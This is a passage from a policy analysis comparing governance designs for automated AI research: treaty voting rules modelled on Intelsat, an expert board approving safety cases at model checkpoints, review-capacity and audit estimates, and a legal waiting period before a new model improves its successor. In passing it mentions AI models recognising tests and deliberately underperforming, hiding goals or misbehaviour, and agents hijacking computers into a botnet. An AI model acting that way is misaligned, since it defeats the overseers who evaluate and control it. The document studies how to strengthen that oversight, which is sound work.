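The 1964 rules were temporary. The United States accepted that it would lose influence later in return for a quick agreement and control over the early choices, especially the type of satellite. The permanent rules took 27 months to negotiate and came into force in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and, after a transition, took management away from COMSAT. MacAskill also proposes temporary rules, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. By then the project would almost certainly have automated its research, so better voting rules in the permanent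 treaty would come too late to affect the decision to automate.

### Why the list is short

MacAskill argues that leaving most decisions to the United States makes the project more feasible and lets it decide faster. American companies lead the field, and the most likely alternative to a joint project is that the United States builds AGI without partners. Each extra decision the United States has to share makes that alternative more attractive to it, and if it stays out of the joint project, its allies get no vote at all.

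Allies can offer to share the cost and provide skilled people and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or close their markets, and Forethought suggests that such threats need not be very believable if the United States is giving up little. A rival proposal, *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, would leave development to companies with shareholders in many countries. The paper claims this would be more practical than an Intelsat-style project, especially if AGI is near.

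The history of Intelsat only partly supports this argument. The United States had the technology and the money to build a satellite system alone, and it joined on terms that kept it in charge. But it also agreed to share fourteen decisions, five more than are on MacAskill's list. One was the type of satellite, the venture's main technical choice. The United States had its own reasons to share, since it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to build or accept ground stations.

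The United States never accepted a high bar for approval in Intelsat. It needed 12.5 of the 39 points that other members held, or about a third, whereas MacAskill's summary would require five of eight partners. A dominant member may accept a longer list of reserved decisions if each is fairly easy to pass. If the eight partners had equal stakes, Intelsat's proportions would mean that the United States needed three of them to approve automated research, or two after 60 days. Intelsat is a single precedent from a technology with much lower stakes, and the United States might be far less willing to share control over the pace of its AI research than over satellite design. Still, the precedent shows that a dominant country can accept an agreement with more than a few reserved decisions.

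The argument from speed is weaker, because MacAskill's own plan allows for delay. In sixty days, the time horizon of the best models would grow by nearly half at the rate METR measured. But the plan pools so many resources in order to get far enough ahead to be able to wait. MacAskill would accept AGI arriving sooner if its developers gained more control over the process, including the ability to stop and start it. A related note from Forethought proposes that the United States pause frontier development for a month once AI crosses certain thresholds, so that countries can negotiate treaties. Anyone who would accept that pause can hardly object to waiting a few weeks for one vote on a research programme. Government boards can also meet often. Washburn said that Intelsat's met about every six weeks.

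### The case for adding automated research

The best argument for a longer list comes from the same series. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved so fast, for so long and with so little outside help that nobody else could resist the project. They therefore want several democratic governments in control, so that if one turned authoritarian the others could oppose it.

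If they are right, the partners need a say before the project automates its AI research, because that automation would start the rapid improvement. A vote on deployment could come after the project had built systems far beyond anyone else's. The other governments would then be voting on how to use an advantage that the United States or its contractor had created without asking them.

MacAskill has since become more doubtful about the whole project, partly because he now thinks a feedback loop driven by software alone is more likely to be fairly mild. But a self-accelerating loop is about as likely as not, so it is hard to defend a treaty that requires a supermajority to decide whether a non-member is in good standing but doesn't require one to start the loop.

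The founders would have to add the decision at the outset, because amendments are major decisions and the United States could block the addition later, when its partners would have less bargaining power. The new item might read "whether, and up to what level, the project's models may choose, run and interpret experiments meant to improve AI models". The treaty text would also need to include the six-of-nine test, because the new item would not restrain anyone without it.

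### Votes in exchange for favours

The risk that governments will demand favours in return for their consent has a precedent at Intelsat. In *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, written before the talks on the permanent treaty, the officials Doyle and Miller (1968) discussed what the United States should do about its veto. European governments wanted a rule that the largest one, two or three members could neither impose a decision nor prevent one. Doyle and Miller thought a permanent veto was unobtainable, and set out the view that the United States should seek "a suitable quid pro quo" for giving up its veto, such as a promise that COMSAT would remain manager for some years.

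The United States lost its dominant vote, and COMSAT got a six-year contract to run most of the system, which Washburn remembered as hard to agree on. This doesn't prove that one was traded for the other. The officials were also bargaining over the voting rules themselves, rather than holding up a satellite launch to win a favour. But they saw nothing improper in trading control over an international organisation for a benefit to an American company, and other governments would presumably think the same way.

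Members of an AI project would have more to trade. MacAskill chose four of the founders for their place in the chip industry, and together those four could block a decision under the six-of-nine test. They might refuse to approve automated research until the project promised to buy more from their companies. Members could also offer favours in return for approval. Suppose the United States needs one more partner's vote, and the Dutch government has serious doubts about the contractor's monitoring. If the United States offers a data centre and the Dutch vote yes, six governments will appear to have accepted the risk, although one of them still thinks it is too high. That would be worse than a delay, because the vote is meant to protect the public.

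A well-written treaty can make such trades less worthwhile. The six-of-nine test already helps, because it takes four governments to block a decision, so one holding out alone has little to trade. A test based on shares alone is riskier, because the founders' 67% is barely enough to carry a decision without other support.

The founders could also divide the benefits in advance. Intelsat's treaty required the committee and COMSAT to try to spread contracts among members roughly in proportion to their shares when bids were comparable in quality, price and timing. This left members less to argue over. MacAskill's draft puts half of the computing power in the United States but does not specify how the other founders would divide the rest. A formula for dividing that half would remove the most obvious bribe.

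Requiring each government to publish its reasons alongside an outside evaluator's report might also help, because a sudden change of mind would be harder to explain. But governments are good at finding respectable reasons, so this would discourage only the crudest deals.

A deadline like Intelsat's would limit what a government could gain by stalling, but it would weaken honest objections just as much. The founders could require five of the eight partners to agree before any automated research programme starts, and lower that threshold to three after 60 days. Three governments with real doubts could then delay the programme only if a fourth joined them, and stopping it for good would take six refusals.

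Some bargaining is unavoidable in a political vote. Founders who still thought the vote too open to it could give the decision to a board of experts, who would have no reason to ask for data centres in return for their votes. Under MacAskill's present draft, countries would bargain very little over automated research, because the United States would not need anyone else's consent.

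## A national project whose expert board approves automated research

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a board of experts for a project with only one government. The paper assumes that the United States has taken over AGI development and runs it as a single project. It suggests ways to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether the project would be wise. Unlike MacAskill's draft treaty, the plan explicitly requires approval for automated research, which would come from technical experts.

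### Four checkpoints for each model

The project's technical teams would have to stop at four kinds of checkpoint in a model's life and ask the board for permission to continue.

| Checkpoint | What the teams want to do next | Bearing on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Start the main training run | Limits how capable the next AI researcher can be |
| After pre-training | Refine the model for particular tasks and add safety features | Can turn a raw model into a useful research agent |
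| Before internal deployment | Let staff use the model | The board can permit some uses and refuse others |
| Each expansion of permissions | Give the model more access to systems, data or computing power | Catches a coding assistant that is about to get its own share of a data centre |

At each checkpoint the teams must present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board must accept it. If the teams can't make the case or the board deadlocks, the model goes no further. Halting a training run is much easier. Any member of the technical staff could do it immediately, as could the President, though keeping the run halted would require increasingly senior approval.

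The board would approve a model only for research uses specified in advance. A model approved as a coding assistant would need another vote before it could start choosing experiments, even if it needed no new access. This would close most of the gap left by MacAskill's phrase "when to deploy a model". Repeated checks also make sense because a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, or hide its goals.

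### The plan for automated research

The checkpoints deal with one model at a time. For automated research, Hastings-Woodhouse adds a plan for the whole project, which the safety teams would write and the board would approve. The plan would set red lines for how much authority people may hand to AI, set a hard limit on how much research may speed up, and list the safety research that AI should do. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the red lines or the limit, so the project would have to work out both.

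The red lines would be fairly easy to enforce. An auditor can check whether a model can start a large training run without a person's signature. The speed limit would be harder to enforce, because a board with a limit of 2 could not have told from METR's estimates whether Anthropic had broken it.

But a limit on the whole project, unlike a refusal at a checkpoint, also covers work that researchers move to other models. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of possible cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that, in the training work it analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but other models absorbed about 85% of the reduction. Researchers had apparently moved much of their work to models without the restrictions, and they might do the same if a board refused one model.

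The board might approve some of the listed safety work early. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

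Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. The two kinds of research are also hard to separate. For example, a method that lets weak models supervise strong ones would also help a lab build stronger models, so permission for "safety research only" could allow more than the board intended.

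### Reviewing thirty times as much work

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a speed limit because review takes time. If automation made development 30 times faster, people might have to spend at least 30 times as many hours on review to keep up.

Suppose the project has 50 reviewers who each review work for 30 hours a week, or 1,500 hours together. If research runs 30 times as fast, the project needs 45,000 hours of review a week, which would take 1,500 reviewers. It would have to find 1,450 more people who can judge frontier AI research, and it could start new agents far faster than it could hire reviewers.

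AI could do some of the reviewing. The table shows how many people the project would then need if they trusted the AI's reviews, and how many if they repeated one in twenty of them. It assumes that repeating a review takes as long as a person would have taken to do the original.

| Share of review that AI does | People needed, no rechecks | People needed, rechecking 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 1,500 |
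| 50% | 750 | 788 |
| 80% | 300 | 360 |
| 90% | 150 | 218 |
| 96.7% | 50 | 123 |
| 100% | 0 | 75 |

The original 50 people are enough only if AI does at least 29/30 of the reviewing and nobody checks its work. If people recheck that work even lightly, 50 are too few no matter how much of the reviewing AI does.

The board could also reverse the calculation to set the speed limit. If AI can reliably do 80% of the reviewing and people recheck one in twenty of its reviews, a team of 50 can keep up with research at about four times the original speed. At 90%, the team can keep up with about seven times the original speed. A limit based on review capacity is easier to defend than a round number, and it would give management a reason to improve its reviewing.

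It is unclear how much reviewing AI can reliably do. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's code changes getting substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% once AI agents reviewed nearly all changes. Anthropic also found that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Some very good engineers had missed those bugs, so AI review does help, but the gain is small compared with a thirtyfold increase in work. If the error rate stayed the same, people still reviewed everything, and AI caught a third of the errors they missed, 20 times as many errors would get through each month as before.

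The error rate may change. Chan and colleagues point out that better models could make fewer mistakes, and that AI agents leave detailed logs and can be watched continuously, which human staff would not accept. But each decision matters more when progress is fast, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors.

Review hours may also have to grow faster than the pace of progress does. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace takes roughly a tenfold gain in productivity. If that is right, and review has to keep up with the amount of work, a lab with 50 reviewers would need about 500 by the time its pace had doubled.

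Human review already seems to be falling behind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines code changes in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%, while reviewers' comments per line fell by more than half. Reviewers with the same amount of time for nearly three times as much code would produce roughly this drop, although cleaner code would also attract fewer comments. The models also still need human attention. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully over the previous six months.

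Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether people understand the research, instead of reviewing all of it. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible, at short notice, to explain it without AI's help. If nobody could explain an important part, the lab would have to hold back every system that depended on it until somebody could. If staff didn't understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one case. That number is almost the same whether the lab produces a thousand pieces of work or thirty thousand, so faster research wouldn't require many more audits. If staff failed to understand only 5% of the work, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. The method can therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but would probably miss a single sabotaged experiment. It also has no track record in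 a real lab.

### What a safety case could show today

Hastings-Woodhouse takes the standard of proof from nuclear power. American regulators expect reactor designers to show that a large-scale core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. The board would set similar limits for AI. The teams would have to show that a model stayed below them, perhaps by explaining its inner workings or by giving a mathematical proof.

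Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet do this for models much more advanced than those of 2025, but thinks the project should keep to the standard anyway and therefore expect to pause. For the most capable models, a rule that seems to permit automated research would often delay it for an unknown length of time. This is one reason some researchers prefer fixed limits on AI research to case-by-case decisions.

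METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report suggests how Hastings-Woodhouse's rule might work in practice. Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence, because the lowest risk that staff could choose on its key question was "less than 50%", and Anthropic had gone back to question the five people who first gave more worrying answers. METR still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, partly because the public had used Claude Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a risky field of science. A board deciding before internal deployment would not have had that evidence from public use, so under the rule it would probably have refused a model that METR later considered low-risk.

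The review was also slow. METR began on March 6 and delivered its final versions on April 27. Its conclusions did not cover Anthropic's more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Reviews of that length at each of the first three checkpoints would add about five months to each model's development. METR was still piloting the process, so a permanent staff inside the project could presumably work faster.

A safety case also has to specify what people will do with the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* criticises one that covered "internal deployment" at Google DeepMind (2026) but did not fully explain which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight. The reviewers could not tell whether the deployment extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A board could hardly approve automated research without these details, because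 the same model might be harmless when tidying code but dangerous when running experiments for a month.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends an easier test, under which a developer need only argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems. A board could apply this today, and it seems adequate for routine tool use. But a multinational lab would probably start behind its rivals, so its models might pass simply because more capable ones were publicly available. Yet someone who rents a public model can't give it a frontier lab's data centre and ask it to design its successor. The acceptable risk would also rise whenever a competitor released a more dangerous system, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse's limit would stay fixed.

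### Whether experts can leave strategy to others

During the Manhattan Project, a panel of four physicists advised the committee on nuclear policy but had no vote. Hastings-Woodhouse wants experts to have binding votes, but only on technical safety, to keep them from becoming too powerful. Other officials would decide how to use AI against adversaries and whether to negotiate.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits in a footnote that there is no clear line between the two, because fear of a rival could affect how much risk the experts tolerate. The board would also set the acceptable level of risk. Experts can check an estimate that a programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide whether the public should run that risk to stay ahead of a rival.

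Hastings-Woodhouse uses much the same distinction elsewhere, citing a 1983 report by the US National Research Council. Risk assessment describes a danger as accurately as possible, while risk management weighs it against other things and so involves value judgments. Hastings-Woodhouse counts decisions to train or deploy models as risk management, so by that definition the board's main decisions are not purely technical.

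The separation can hold when the evidence is clear. If a safety case shows that the risk is far below the limit, experts can approve the programme without thinking about China. If the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually will be for some time, their views on the race with China will influence their decision. Politicians can reduce this influence by setting the limit before anyone knows which programme it will stop.

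The government would still influence the decision by choosing the experts, and its choices could make the board stricter or more lenient. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts of catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how respondents saw the danger.

Several governments would also worry that the leading country could become a dictatorship, which the board has no mandate to consider and which Forethought's plan is meant to make harder. A large automated research workforce could pass every technical test and still give one government far too much power. A safety case of this kind wouldn't reveal that, so other countries need a say that doesn't depend on the experts finding a fault.

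### A board that answers to several states

Hastings-Woodhouse models the expert board's appointments on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The President nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. If two thirds of a five-member board must agree, a proposal needs four votes, including at least one from outside the largest party. A multinational lab could apply the same cap to nationality, with the same voting rule, so that American experts alone could not approve automated research.

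The member states could elect the board jointly, from a list drawn up by their scientific academies, and give its members fixed terms. If each state instead appointed its own expert and could recall them, the experts would tend to vote as their governments wished, and the bargaining over data centres and contracts would return. With a jointly elected board, some countries would have no national on it, and would reasonably want to see the evidence for themselves.

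Hastings-Woodhouse would give the board the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors have. A multinational lab's treaty should guarantee this access, especially if the contractor comes from the largest member state. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review but did not use it. A contractor with a similar right could keep a critical review from the lab's other owners. But a full safety case describes the weak points in a lab's monitoring, and sending it to nine governments would make a leak more likely. The board could see everything, while a few security-cleared officials from each state could read the board's reasoning, any dissents and the risk estimates.

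National regulators could take over part of the job. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that they might eventually approve the largest training runs in advance, based on a safety case, much as regulators approve rocket launches. Belfield also proposes a joint project led by the United States and its allies. But if the host country's regulator decided, its partners would have no vote. Like MacAskill's rule for outside projects, this approval requirement would not cover a lab that automated its research with a model it already had.

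The member states would soon be overwhelmed if they voted at every checkpoint themselves. If the lab trained four large models a year and expanded each one's permissions five times, they would hold 32 votes a year. A council that met every six weeks, as Intelsat's did, would face about four votes at each meeting. Few delegates could assess the technical file for each vote, and delegates could use any vote to ask for favours.

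The member states would do better to vote on the plan for automated research and leave individual approvals to the board. The plan would have to set the permitted uses, red lines, acceptable risk and amount of human review in enough detail to bind the experts. If it required only "adequate oversight", the states would have handed the whole decision to the board. They would vote again when the plan expired or when management wanted to go beyond it.

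The member states would also have to decide what happens when the board rejects a safety case and the director still wants to proceed, perhaps because a rival is close. The programme should stay paused unless a supermajority of them votes to accept the risk. Governments in a race might accept it too readily, but they would have to overrule their own experts on the record.

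## Amodei's waiting period before a new model may improve the next

Experts and governments need time to study a new model before it is used to develop the next one, but current laws don't give them any. On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed a US federal law requiring a company that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make later models more capable. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the passage and calls the idea promising, though Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, wants a much bigger slowdown.

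The reasons for the wait go back to September, when Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Amodei was also worried by the Hugging Face breach, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about such dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and Amodei thought that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

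### A line drawn by date

Amodei argues that self-improvement is a matter of degree. For years, companies have used models to make their chips' arithmetic more efficient and to write code that filters training data. Amodei thinks no company should attempt full recursive self-improvement, which is at the far end of the range, and wants the law to draw a line somewhere between that and the existing uses.

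The waiting period draws the line by date, which is a real advantage because companies have had so much trouble defining automated research. An auditor only has to check when training ended and when the model first worked on AI research, not judge whether the model "leads" a research project or merely "collaborates" on it.

An auditor would need fairly simple records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to log every job that runs on their computers. When staff use a model internally, the log would show who used which model, when, and which research jobs the model started. An auditor could search the log for research that relied on a model still in its waiting period. Dean and Larsen warn that basic logging would not stop a company determined to cheat, and suggest further checks.

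Some of the wording still needs work, because a lab could split one large improvement into ten small ones, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Romeo Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) offers a definition that avoids this. Under a two-month lag, a lab could use a model for AI research only if it was no more capable than the models the lab had two months earlier. The rule should also cover models still in training, since OpenAI used one for mathematics before its training was finished.

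The rule has a larger gap, because it doesn't limit how much of the research a model may do after the wait. On day 61, a lab could hand its entire research programme to the new model without breaking the rule. Amodei calls the waiting period a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but on its own the wait would only slow that process down.

Prevention would depend on other parts of the plan. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. After a well-defined administrative process, the government could block a release, training run or internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its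 latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also wants to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

No law in California, New York or the European Union gives a government that power over a model its developer never sells. Lifland supports such a power but expects contested decisions, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. The agency would have the same problem as Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board, but the waiting period would apply even if nobody could agree on how dangerous the model was.

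### Anthropic's fourteen days

Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that safety and security staff can use the model immediately. Amodei describes the company's new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The recommended wait is 60 to 90 days, and Reuters attributed the difference to pressure on AI companies from investors and rivals. Amodei said that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

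Anthropic also put off the main training run of its next model from November to January at the earliest. The company wants to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. No incident prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

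Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that it would push dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the training run can use six more weeks of improvements when it starts. A 14-day wait for every model would have a larger effect, because it would slow the research itself.

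### Estimates of the delay

Two groups made quick estimates of how long a legal waiting period would delay AI milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to superintelligence. Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones: an AI that can fully automate AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

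| Wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

The delay is small because a lab keeps working during the wait with its best older model, which is only slightly behind. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR measured, a model 60 days behind has about 68% of the newest model's time horizon, and a model 14 days behind has about 92%. When the newest model can do 27-hour tasks, the older one could do tasks of about 18 hours with a 60-day lag or 25 hours with a 14-day lag. The loss in research speed is even smaller if, as Tadepalli assumes, a lab has many short tasks and few long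 ones.

A 60-day wait can still cause a delay of more than 60 days, because each model arrives a little late and so does its help with the next one. The growth model of the feedback loop gives a rough idea of how long the delay would be. In its accelerating case (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4), AI does all the research, and the wait makes research effort depend on how good the software was 60 days ago rather than today.

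| Doubling of software | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12.2 months | 12.8 months |
| 5th | 6.9 months | 7.1 months | 7.7 months |
| 10th | 3.4 months | 3.6 months | 4.2 months |
| All ten | 5.8 years | 6.0 years | 6.4 years |

The 60-day wait adds a little over three weeks to each doubling. That is 7% of the first doubling but more than 20% of the tenth, so the wait has little effect while progress is slow and more as it speeds up. Amodei compares it to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction in check. The comparison is reasonably accurate, because the wait prevents the infinite growth that this equation would otherwise reach within eight years, though the doublings would still keep getting shorter. Growth stays finite because the effort at any moment depends on software that already existed 60 days earlier.

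The published estimates are less certain than a figure like 126 days suggests. Both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they support each other less than they seem to. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to anchor the model by estimating how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They then project that speed-up forward until a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI. Lifland gives medians from wide distributions and generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

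Changing one assumption can move the forecast by much more than any of these waits would. In a variant of the model by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in June 2027 if AI's judgment about which results have real value improves as fast as its other research skills, and in February 2029 if that judgment improves a sixth as fast. Tadepalli also argues that if more computing power for experiments explains over half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, a rule that limits only the use of new models would not address the larger cause. Tadepalli thinks this favours limits on research computing power.

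The exact number of days probably doesn't matter much for a lab's founders. A 60-day wait gains months rather than years under any of these estimates.

### Too short, or too much government

Critics who want a much bigger slowdown find the 14-day wait almost insulting. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, but changed the 50 to 85 after the November essay. Häggström also supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days of delay even if all research stopped during each one, and Gould and Bostock's model estimates less than half that delay.

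The criticism is right by Amodei's own standard. In his September essay, he hoped for an extra year or two, and Gould and Bostock point out that the November proposals don't provide it. The agency could lengthen the wait, but it would have to do so several times over. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. It would resume only if those talks failed and China was determined to race.

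Waiting also gives a government time to examine each new model before the lab uses it for research. That takes a few weeks per model, and the government gets those weeks whether the wait delays superintelligence by four months or four days. This matters a great deal to a council that has to vote, though it won't reassure someone who thinks the world needs ten more years.

Others object to giving government so much power. In September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability, rather than a system of approvals, to discipline companies. Sacks also said of fears that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic", in an interview that month quoted in CBS News' *It's up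 to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation has also brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules for its own benefit.

The charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit the waiting period very well. Companies usually seek rules that burden smaller competitors, but Parekh notes that Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. While the leaders waited, the companies behind them could catch up a little. The charge fits the testing and the embedded evaluators better, because a rich company can afford them more easily than one that has only just reached the frontier.

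The two sides disagree less about liability than they seem to. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have followed every rule, but thinks liability alone can't ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it can't, because a company's incentives don't match the public's. Liability would do even less to ensure safety at a multinational lab, because governments usually protect the international organisations they create from lawsuits in national courts, so an injured person might have nobody to sue. Sacks expects courts to impose discipline after harm occurs, so the member states would have to impose it beforehand instead.

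### Rivals who do not wait

Anthropic's competitors have made no matching promise. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models. A federal law would remove this problem among American companies but not between the United States and China. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a 60-day wait delays American superintelligence by 126 days and China loses no time, the delay would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead.

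China would probably lose some time too. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, and could steal the models or the methods behind them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that Chinese companies would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly. This reply is stronger if the rule also delays the model's release. If a company could sell a model to the public but not use it for its own research, competitors could still use it for theirs.

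Parrack (2026) thinks in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that measuring the American lead in months misses the country's main advantage, about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly takes the place of researchers, so the United States could lose a few months and make them up. Mowshowitz adds that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and supports the bills Amodei recommends to tighten chip export controls.

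These replies work for the United States and for a multinational lab that includes it. If mid-sized countries built a lab without the United States, the lab would have no lead to give up and no extra computers to help it catch up. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the whole European Union has a third of China's computing capacity. Such a lab would lose the full time of each wait, and if it waited alone, the leading companies would take no notice.

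That drawback is still far smaller than that of a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later from a worse position, but sees pacing as a choice of how fast to go. During a 60-day wait, a lab continues to train models, run experiments and use AI in research, but its research staff don't have the newest model yet.

Anthropic's wording also creates a problem if the lab starts behind its competitors. If the wait applies only to a model that "advances the frontier", none of the lab's models would have to wait as long as competitors had better ones. The lab could also rent a competitor's new model and use it for AI research immediately. The treaty should therefore apply the wait to any model more capable than those the lab already uses for research, whoever trained it. This would increase the lab's competitive disadvantage,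 since outsiders might be using a model freely while the lab's researchers could not. The members could soften the rule for models that have been on public sale for some time.

### What member states could do with sixty days

Management has to wait anyway, so the member states can study a model and vote on it during that time without slowing the lab further. A vote delays the lab only if it runs past the end of the wait. This resolves much of the complaint that governments are too slow.

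Fourteen days would be too few. METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1, or two calendar weeks, so the wait would end at about the time the evaluators finished testing. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies might publish summaries of their computing use every two weeks, but these would come no sooner, so the governments would receive little more than a notice before the wait ended.

In a 60-day waiting period, an outside evaluator could have the first 30 days, the same length as the outside review in Anthropic's policy. The expert board could then take two weeks to write its advice, leaving the governments 16 days to read it and vote. Their representatives would need authority to decide, because there would be no time to refer each question back to a cabinet. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report took 52 days, so a review that thorough would need the 90-day version.

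The table shows how much a later decision would cost the lab's researchers, again assuming that horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Days from end of training to permission | Share of the newest time horizon available for research | What fits into the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 92% | A short outside test |
| 60 | 68% | Outside review, expert advice and a vote |
| 90 | 57% | A review as long as METR's, and a vote |
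| 180 | 32% | A wait for the next meeting of a council that meets twice a year |

The last row is a good argument against a council that meets twice a year. With Gould and Bostock's figures, every day added to the wait for all models delays superintelligence by about two days, so a council that was routinely a month late would delay it by about two months. One late vote on one model would delay it much less. But even with prompt votes, a lab that trained four models a year would have its newest model barred from research for about 240 days of the year with a 60-day wait, and for 360 days with a 90-day wait. In the second case, each model would become available to researchers just as its successor finished training.

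During the wait, the lab would also gather evidence that could not have been in a safety case written beforehand. Staff could use the new model for chemistry, customer service or ordinary software work under close monitoring, and the evaluator could see how often it cheated or exceeded its instructions. Two months of supervised work would be weaker evidence than the months of public use that reassured METR about Claude Opus 4.6, and would reveal little about how the model behaves when it runs experiments for weeks. But an expert board would still have more evidence than on the day training ended.

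How much the waiting period improves safety depends on how the lab uses its computers during it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, moving computing power early from customers to safety research cuts it to 51%. Also cutting capability research improves the result by no more than one percentage point, under limits on how much customers may lose and how long any capability may be delayed. The starting risk is an assumption and the model is highly simplified, but the result is still a reason not to treat delay as a safety measure in itself. A multinational lab with few customers couldn't take much computing power from them. The member states could instead require it to test the new AI model using part of the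 computing power that model would have used for research.

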